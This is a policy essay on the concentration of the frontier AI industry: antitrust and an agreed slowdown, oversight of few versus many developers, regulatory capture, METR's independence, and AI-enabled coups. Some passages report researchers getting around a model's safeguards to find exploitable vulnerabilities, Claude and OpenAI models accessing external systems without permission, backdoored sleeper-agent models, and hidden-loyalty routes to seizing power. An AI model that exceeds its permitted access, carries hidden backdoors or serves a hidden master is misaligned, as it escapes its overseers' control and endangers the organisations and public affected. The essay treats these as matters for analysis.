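The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without asking what effect they had. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

An agreement to slow down could fall into the first group, because competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly are arguably restricting output. If a court decided that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, even a compelling safety reason probably wouldn't make it lawful. Holland & Knight thinks developers would be in a much stronger position in court if they paid for safety research together and each set its own timetable. A federal statute on joint research partly protects such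 projects.

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration was unsympathetic and called the bid "moat-digging".

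The case for a waiver only to talk about safety is weak. Chris Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and didn't need one. Several experts told reporters that antitrust officials had already said companies may share information on cybersecurity. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and describes four ways to do it in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse" and offers its own way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

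If existing law already allows safety talks, an exemption would only add permission for what the law now forbids, which is the conduct most likely to hurt competition. That is a good reason to refuse a broad exemption. But it doesn't solve Amodei's problem, because a joint limit on the speed of progress carries much more legal risk than a conversation about cybersecurity.

By 20 September four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed with each other, and chief executives may praise the same essay on the same day only because they share an opinion.

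An American waiver might not be enough. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and the only safe harbour it has created since then for standards that competitors set together covers sustainability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down, and says OpenAI*.

A statute would avoid most of the risk under the Sherman Act, because companies that Congress orders to slow down don't need to agree with one another to do so. Amodei's November plan relies mainly on legislation, so it carries less of this risk than his September plan, but it is more open to the complaint that large companies write rules to suit themselves.

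### Is it a cartel?

David Sacks answered the September essay the next day, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He told Amodei and Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down, saying that their two companies had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting relief from antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". He also thought self-interest would make them more careful, because they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

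Sacks is right that either company can slow down alone, as Anthropic then did. But he ended by telling both that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". If the two companies do have a duopoly, an agreement between them is what the Sherman Act is most likely to forbid.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* explains how a slowdown could save AI developers money. Developers lose money because they must spend so much to keep up with each other. If they all slowed down, they could spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. The article compares the plan with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which the American government let industries coordinate, and with railway cartels that lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others. Embedded evaluators would similarly reveal whether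 a developer was exceeding the agreed pace.

The comparison between an agreed slowdown and a cartel is apt, but it doesn't show whether the members' motive is safety or profit. Each member gains by cheating in either case, so an honest safety pact needs inspectors as much as a cartel does.

The savings alone wouldn't entrench anyone, either. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market, five developers each had fixed costs of $10 billion and just broke even. If a pact let each of them cut those costs to $7 billion, each would make $3 billion a year. Those profits would attract newcomers, and the market could now support seven developers. The five could keep their profits only if something else kept others out, such as a licence or a shortage of data centres.

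The events of the autumn don't look much like the work of a cartel. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was postponing its next model. Those releases partly reflect work that Google did before September, so they are weak evidence about how fast it is moving now. Anthropic's delay is also hard to interpret. One critic quoted by Hot Air suspected that the company had missed its own schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint, which outsiders can't easily check.

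Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that overrode product liability. Amodei answered that part of the charge in his second essay, in November. He wrote that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to volunteer either point.

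### Whom a speed limit favours

Townhall claims that the four-month gap between open models and the best closed ones will close on its own "unless Washington keeps it open". Whether a slowdown would keep the gap open depends on which developers have to slow down.

Suppose the leading developer scores 100 on an index of AI capability and gains 14 points a year, roughly the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. A follower four months behind improves at the same speed, so it scores 14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points lower, at 95.3. The table shows what both would score eight months later under different rules.

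| Rule | Leader | Follower | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 109.3 | 104.7 | 4 months |
| Only the leader held to 7 points a year | 104.7 | 104.7 | None |
| Everyone held to 7 points a year | 104.7 | 100 | 8 months |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | None |

If the limit applies only to the leader, the follower gains 7 points a year on the leader and catches up in eight months (4.7 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.67 years). If it applies to everyone, the gap stays at 4.7 points, but the follower takes eight months instead of four to reach the leader's current level. The leader can then sell each new level of capability for twice as long before the follower matches it.

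More seriously, the uniform limit could entrench the leader by preventing followers from catching up, however good their ideas. Without a limit, a follower with a better idea might improve by 28 points a year and draw level in four months. In 2024 Anthropic and Google both briefly overtook OpenAI, which a strict speed limit would have prevented. Exempting start-ups wouldn't fully solve the problem. A start-up could catch up freely while it was small, but the limit would begin to apply just as it drew level with the leaders.

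An American law also can't hold every developer to the same speed. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If American developers slowed to gaining 7 points a year while Chinese developers kept gaining 14, the Chinese developers would catch up in one to two years. He wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which would also slow Chinese developers and preserve more of the American lead.

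Amodei's proposed standards, which rise with capability, work a bit like the ceiling in the last row of the table. The leader is the first to face each new standard and has to solve the safety problem before it can go on. Followers gain time while the leader works on the problem, and more if it publishes the solution.

The effect of the waiting period depends on which models it covers. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to models that advance the frontier of capabilities. If Congress copied that wording, the leader would have to wait after each advance, but a follower whose new model only matched the leader's could use it immediately. A leader that trained two frontier-advancing models a year and was delayed 25 days on each would lose a four-month lead in about two and a half years. If the law instead compared each model with the same developer's previous one, the follower would have to wait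 too, so the rule would not help it catch up.

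## The case that fewer developers are easier to oversee

An agreed slowdown like the one Amodei proposed is easier to arrange among three companies than among twenty, because three companies form only three pairs that have to trust each other, while twenty form 190. People who worry about dangerous AI can see other advantages in a small industry, whether regulation or computing costs made it small.

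With fewer developers, inspectors can give each one more attention. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million, which the think tank Third Way considers too small to assess models reliably. If CAISI spent it all on inspections, it would have $5 million for each of three developers, or $750,000 for each of twenty. The advantage would shrink if the three trained as many models as the twenty would have.

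A large company also has more to lose from an accident. Suppose an AI disaster would cost the industry $10 billion in sales, with each company losing sales in proportion to its market share. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of disaster by one percentage point would be worth $33 million a year to a company with a third of the market, but only $5 million to one with a twentieth. The larger company would therefore pay for precautions that the smaller one would skip.

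### Less racing and better security

In "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. (The danger also rose when teams knew more about each other's progress, so inspectors who revealed developers' capabilities could make a race worse.)

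*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers the extreme case of a single Western project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Such a project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. It could also pool the West's computing power and build a bigger lead over China. That lead could allow the United States to slow down when AI became dangerous, so faster development now might mean less racing later.

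A single project might protect its models better too. It would have one set of security systems to defend, more money to spend on them, and probably the government's best protection. Security matters for oversight because a thief who copies a model's trained parameters can run it where no inspector will see it.

Forethought doubts that these benefits would be large. China might merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal the model. Teams within one project can still race each other, and a very large project would give spies more employees and buildings to target. Governments could also regulate racing between several companies and help all of them with security. Forethought tentatively opposes a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Going from twenty developers to five would keep some competition and seems less likely to provoke China than a single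 project, but the safety benefits would also be smaller.

### The weakest developer

Some disasters need only one careless company. If a terrorist used one developer's model to make a pandemic virus, the other developers' caution would protect nobody. Suppose each of n developers has the same yearly chance p of a grave failure, and one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. Then

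chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, the chance rises quickly with the number of developers:

| Developers | Yearly chance of at least one grave failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 20 | 33.2% |

This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that grow with a developer's number of users. A data leak at one of three equal-sized developers exposes a third of all users, while a leak at one of twenty exposes a twentieth. Leaks are rarer with three developers, but each is bigger. If each developer has a 2% chance of a leak each year, the expected share of users exposed is 2% a year in both cases.

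The independence assumption also exaggerates the benefit of having few developers. Developers buy the same chips, use similar training methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so one flaw could affect them all. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a failure that hits every developer at once, and each also has a separate 1% chance of failing alone. Each developer's total risk is still about 2%, but the chance of at least one failure is 3.9% with three developers and 19% with twenty. That gap is 15 percentage points, compared with 27 if each developer's 2% risk were independent. If all the risk were shared, the number of developers would not affect the chance of a failure.

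Each developer's risk may also change with the number of developers. Twenty developers would be as safe as three if competition or regulation cut each one's risk from 2% to 0.3%. Racing between developers would instead raise each one's risk.

The additional developers are also likely to be smaller and to have weaker models. If three leaders each have a 2% risk of failure and seventeen small developers each have a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 7.5%, compared with 5.9% for the leaders alone. Cutting each leader's risk to about 1.4% would reduce the total risk as much as closing all seventeen small developers. The case for having fewer developers is therefore much stronger if the small developers' models are nearly as dangerous as the leaders'.

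### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to police each other's safety. INPO sends experienced operators, some of them from other members' plants, to inspect each plant. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* quotes a nuclear consultant as saying that INPO's oversight "goes well beyond" that of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

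*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. INPO relies on pressure instead. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO keeps its reports confidential, but its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. It can also complain to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it came out with more authority.

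Utilities accepted this partly because each had a financial stake in the others' safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator has to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that this made operators one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued more broadly that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

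The United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO's founding, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so this record can't be credited to INPO alone. There was at least one near miss, in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid to its thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant.

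INPO is weaker evidence that a small industry is easier to oversee than it first seems. It had 27 members when it described itself in a document published by the NRC, but more than 50 utilities owned or were building nuclear plants when it began. Peer inspection therefore worked among dozens of companies when each had reason to care about the rest. New entrants have been harder to include. Several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join, and INPO said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that it had communicated little with some new reactor companies, many of which make very small reactors.

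*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper, draws eight lessons for AI developers from nuclear power and aviation, four of them based on the nuclear industry. AI developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, but membership is optional and the Forum has no statutory authority. AI developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act. Congress could create one by making every frontier developer contribute when the damage from a competitor's accident exceeds that competitor's insurance, which would give developers a reason to inspect each other.

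Even INPO's admirers don't want such a body to replace government regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered recommending one for offshore drilling to supplement strong federal oversight, according to Claims Journal (2010). In slides for CISAC, a security centre at Stanford, INPO's former head James Ellis called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

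### Canada's large banks

Six banks hold about 90% of Canadian bank assets, and a single federal office supervises their financial soundness. None of the six failed in the 2008 financial crisis, while more than 400 American banks failed between 2008 and 2011. During the Great Depression, about 9,000 American banks failed and no Canadian bank did.

The economic historians Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff attribute much of this difference to the structure of the two systems. Canada developed a few national banks under one strong regulator, while the United States had thousands of small banks and several competing regulators. The two bank failures in Canada in 1985 are consistent with this explanation, since both banks were small and based in Alberta.

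But a national bank is also safer because it lends in many regions, while a bank that lends in only one farming state can fail after a bad harvest. That advantage has no obvious parallel in AI. The Canadian government also helped lenders in 2008 by buying about C$69 billion of their insured mortgages.

Iceland's banking system was even more concentrated. Three banks dominated it, and all three collapsed within about a week in October 2008, even though the regulator had only a few large banks to watch. The banks had borrowed heavily abroad in similar ways, so they failed together when foreign lending dried up.

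### The June 2026 suspension

The American government has shown that it can act quickly against a large AI developer. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

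Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Anthropic promised to show officials its most powerful future models before release and to assign technical staff to help them test the models. Officials could hardly work that closely with twenty developers.

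The order was fast, but it may have been a mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, the government removed one company's product and left the same capability available from other developers. Third Way cites the order as an example of opaque, ad hoc governance.

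The small number of developers probably had little to do with the speed. The government could have sent the same letter to any of twenty American companies, if each kept its model on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. The warning came from Amazon, which supplies Anthropic's computing but also sells its own models. Forethought notes that competing developers have a reason to examine each other's systems, and a more concentrated industry would have fewer competitors to do this.

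### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the accord, each developer of frontier models should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee all three, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

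The accord supports the idea that a few companies can agree quickly, but it requires little of them. It is voluntary and establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Even so, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is therefore weak evidence that the same companies could agree to something demanding, such as a limit on the speed of progress. Amodei himself called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

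By the time the six companies signed, three had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a large safety budget and a valuable reputation should prevent failures of this kind. According to a New York Times report that Basu describes, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking external systems.

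These incidents don't show that large developers are more careless than small ones, because large developers run more capable models on a much bigger scale, and small ones may have failures that nobody hears about. But having few developers clearly doesn't make them safe or transparent. Brundage (2026) and many co-authors warn that outsiders can't reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to hope that a company will disclose a dangerous failure. Having few developers makes inspection easier, but a law still has to require it.

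### Developers outside the circle

Kimi K2.7 also illustrates an objection to relying on a few American companies. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, is known for releasing open-weight models, which American authorities cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

Supporters of a small industry can reply that the leaders usually reach dangerous capabilities first. If open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, as Townhall estimates, then when inspectors find a new hacking ability in a leading model, software companies have about four months to repair their products before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That may be long enough to fix many vulnerabilities, but it would help much less against an engineered virus, because a vaccine could take far longer to develop and distribute.

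The weakest-developer formula gives a rough idea of how much developers beyond the government's reach matter. Suppose three leaders each have a 2% yearly chance of a grave failure, and seven developers beyond the government's reach each have a 1% chance. The total yearly risk is 12.3%. If inspections cut each leader's risk to 0.5%, the total falls by a third, to 8.2%. Even if oversight eliminated the leaders' risk, the other seven would still pose a 6.8% risk. Stricter inspections could also slow the leaders down and let the others catch up, which would leave less time to prepare defences. Once inspections have greatly reduced the leaders' risk, export controls on chips and better protection against theft might do more good than more inspections.

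## The case that fewer developers capture regulators and gather power

A developer with a third of the market has more reason to pay for safety than one with a twentieth, but it also has more reason to pay for lobbying. Suppose a $100 million campaign would weaken a rule and save the industry $900 million. Three equal developers would save $300 million each, so any of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Twenty equal developers would save $45 million each, so none would pay unless others shared the cost.

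Regulatory capture is easier to organise in a small industry. A few companies may employ most of the people who understand the technology, and a government that relies on their products may hesitate to punish them. Some people also fear that whoever controls the most capable AI could use it to seize political power, even if the regulator is honest. Capture has a long history in other industries, but nobody has seized power with AI, so that fear depends on reasoning about future systems.

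### Market power and political protection

*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which market power and political power reinforce each other up to a point. In the discussion-paper version (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021), two firms compete year after year, and one has better technology. A self-interested politician can set a minimum technical standard that only the leader meets, which shuts the follower out. The leader shares its extra profit with the politician.

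Suppose the leading developer would earn $6 billion a year with competitors and $10 billion without them. Protection from competition is then worth $4 billion a year to it. Because a firm can improve its technology only while it is in the market, the leader can also extend its lead during the years it is protected.

The loop stops if the leader gets too far ahead. Suppose it would earn $11 billion competing with the follower and $11.5 billion alone. Protection is then worth only half a billion dollars to the leader, so the politician can't charge much for it. She gains more by dropping the standard and letting the follower catch up until protection is valuable again. The leader foresees this and stops investing just before that point. It remains a protected monopolist, and technology stops improving, usually at a lower level than if the politician had promised to protect the leader forever.

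This is a warning about standards that only the leader can meet, but the model leaves out the public, which might want a standard for its own safety. The model's prediction of stagnation has also fit AI poorly so far, because the leading developers keep spending more on computing.

Some evidence supports each half of the loop. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested whether American companies lobbied more after mergers between 1999 and 2017. They added the merging companies' lobbying together before the deal as well as after it, so that combining two budgets would not count as an increase. After the average merger, the companies spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying every six months, a rise of about 15% to 35%. The rise was greater when the companies were large or in the same industry. Campaign contributions also seemed to rise, but that result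 was weaker.

Companies might merge and lobby as parts of the same plan, which would make the merger's effect on lobbying look larger than it is. Cowgill and colleagues partly addressed this by using economy-wide waves of mergers, and they found little sign that companies had lobbied more beforehand to get their deals approved. But they also cite McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), who found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

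More lobbying doesn't necessarily bring more market power, but some evidence suggests that political connections can. In *Market Power and Political Connections*, Fan and Zhou (2023) studied this effect using a procedure that changes how much influence members of Congress have on committees. They estimated that 10% more connections with important committee members raised a company's markup, the gap between its prices and costs, by 0.58 percentage points. They attribute this to weaker competition for government contracts. The finding could matter for AI developers that sell to the government, but it doesn't show that regulators shut out their rivals.

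### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it delegates much of the checking to employees whose salaries the manufacturers pay. These employees know the aircraft best, and the FAA could hardly hire enough engineers to replace them.

In 2011 Boeing risked losing a major customer to Airbus's more efficient A320neo. It responded with the 737 MAX, an update of an old design. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing later made the software more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to play down the differences from older 737s, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each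 plane if pilots needed simulator training.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the unchanged design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected. It also cites a 2016 survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. None of this required a bribe, because the FAA relied on the knowledge of people whose jobs depended on Boeing.

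Boeing is one of only two makers of large airliners and a major defence contractor. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to avoid trial on a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors later said Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the government dropped the case. Boeing's importance may have helped it, though prosecutors also cited the risk of losing at trial.

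The FAA was much tougher once the danger was public. It grounded the MAX for 20 months and capped its production in 2024 after a panel blew off a plane in flight. So the FAA could stop Boeing despite the company's importance, but did so only after a second crash. AI developers are probably easier to stop for now, judging by the government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. That could change if hospitals and government departments came to rely on one developer and couldn't switch quickly.

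### Is METR independent?

METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator, is the nearest thing frontier AI has to a referee. Critics say its donors, staff and need for access tie it too closely to Anthropic.

METR says that it is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but in an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said it was open to them if they came from people below senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

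In the most widely shared accusation, the blogger Kevin Bass claims that METR is indirectly funded in part by Anthropic shares that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave away, through his foundation, Good Ventures, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it and cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At a valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth up to $7.7 billion. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would then cost the holder up to $77 million, more than the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

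Moskovitz says his foundation holds all of the shares and he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not go to his organisation. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears on METR's published list of donors, but the list is incomplete.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes the narrower claim that METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, had awarded RAND and METR a joint grant of about $38 million. This seems to be a different grant, so it neither confirms nor refutes Gyges's claim. If Gyges is right and the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it was about 14% of the total. The public records therefore support METR's statement that developers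 don't pay it, but they don't rule out indirect support from people with a stake in Anthropic.

METR's dependence on access is easier to establish. It gets free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", and it needs a developer's permission to inspect its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. METR would struggle to meet a strict version of that standard, as would any evaluator that a developer can dismiss.

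The terms of access for outside reviewers have at least improved. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these reviewers could publish. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

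Personal ties are harder to write rules about. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects that evaluators who work beside AI company employees for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the evaluators' own independence standard does not address this because its employment check misses pending job offers. He also says the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

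METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Its work is some evidence in its favour. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on gave little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. But such findings do a developer little harm. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a later METR review questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that could delay a model worth billions.

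When there are few developers, each has a lot of leverage over METR, but METR has too few staff to assess many. If it assesses three developers and one shuts it out, it loses a third of its subject matter. Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees. If each developer required six of them, METR could cover only five developers, even with nearly all its staff working on nothing else.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

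Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. It charges them fees, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

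Gyges argues that societies normally let industries regulate themselves only in fields such as entertainment, where government rules would threaten free speech. FINRA and INPO, the nuclear inspection body, are counterexamples. But both have a government regulator behind them, and Karpf thinks that is what makes close supervision work in banking.

| Referee | Who pays | Who can end its oversight |
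|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, with free model use from developers | The developer |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| A body like FINRA | Developers, through compulsory fees | The government |
| A public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Congress |

A body like FINRA would therefore solve METR's biggest problem, because a developer could not expel an inspector it disliked. But FINRA has had serious failures. A 2009 review commissioned by its own board found that its staff had received several warnings about Allen Stanford's investment fraud years before it collapsed and had not acted effectively on them.

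The comparison with AI is also weak because FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one and lose little of its fee income. A body funded equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if it expelled one. Those five would also supply most of its experts, and they might agree on standards that suited all of them and hurt a sixth developer. Giving outsiders a majority on the body's board and fixing its budget in law would reduce these risks.

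*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes several competing certifiers, licensed by the government. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might improve the certifiers' work, but it could also make them lenient, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies they rated chose and paid them. The proposal includes safeguards against this, but if there were only three developers, a strict certifier could still lose a third of its potential business when one of them went elsewhere.

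### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove an old protection against dictatorship, which is that seizing a country has required the help of many people who can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowd around the Russian parliament.

If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate. Forethought describes three ways this could happen.

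- **Open loyalty.** A head of government could replace human staff with AI systems that obey him personally, including in the armed forces.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them. If that model then helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might adopt the results without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use huge numbers of copies to plan, hack or design weapons.

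The argument is speculative because it depends on AI that is far more capable and more widely trusted than today's. The idea of hidden loyalty has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic researchers later detected it with a simple test of a model's internal activity, but they had built the models themselves and knew what to look for.

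### Why several developers might check one another

Forethought objects to a single Western project largely because nobody outside it would have comparable AI. Several developers would have to compete for customers, which would spread their best systems more widely. They could also use their own models to check each other's for hidden loyalties, and an employee who refused to take part in a plot could find similar work elsewhere.

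But more developers also means more people who might try to seize power. Suppose insiders at each developer have a 0.2% chance of trying each year.

| | Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Yearly chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Five comparable developers | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| One leader and four far behind | 0.2% from the leader | 50% | 0.1% |

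Five developers are safer than one here only if competition cuts an attempt's chance of success to less than a fifth of what it would be with one developer. That is plausible if the other four have systems nearly as good as the leader's, but much less so if the leader is far ahead, because weaker competitors provide little protection. The benefit therefore depends on having several developers at the frontier, and many small ones would not provide it.

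Competition between developers also does little about open loyalty. A president who wanted an obedient AI army could buy it from any developer willing to build it. That danger calls for legal limits on military AI and models that refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order.

### Antimonopoly rules and a public regulator

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman propose regulating AI with the kinds of rules that American governments have used for railways, telephone networks and utilities. Structural separation would stop a company from both owning an essential service and competing with the customers who need it. Non-discrimination rules would make the service's owner offer everyone the same terms. A public option, such as government-owned computing, would give companies and researchers an alternative to private providers.

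These tools fit AI's supply chain well, because Google and Amazon sell computing power to Anthropic while developing competing models. A non-discrimination rule would stop either from favouring its own models when chips were scarce. Full separation is riskier, because Google DeepMind can now rely on Google's profits and might fall behind if it had to raise billions on its own, leaving one fewer developer at the frontier.

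In a VoxEU column on their merger research, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti suggest that merger guidelines could consider lobbying power. Ducci and Miller oppose using antitrust this way, arguing that antitrust regulators' attempts to reduce big companies' political influence may make the problem worse. Merger rules might also miss the relevant AI deals. For example, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff without buying the company.

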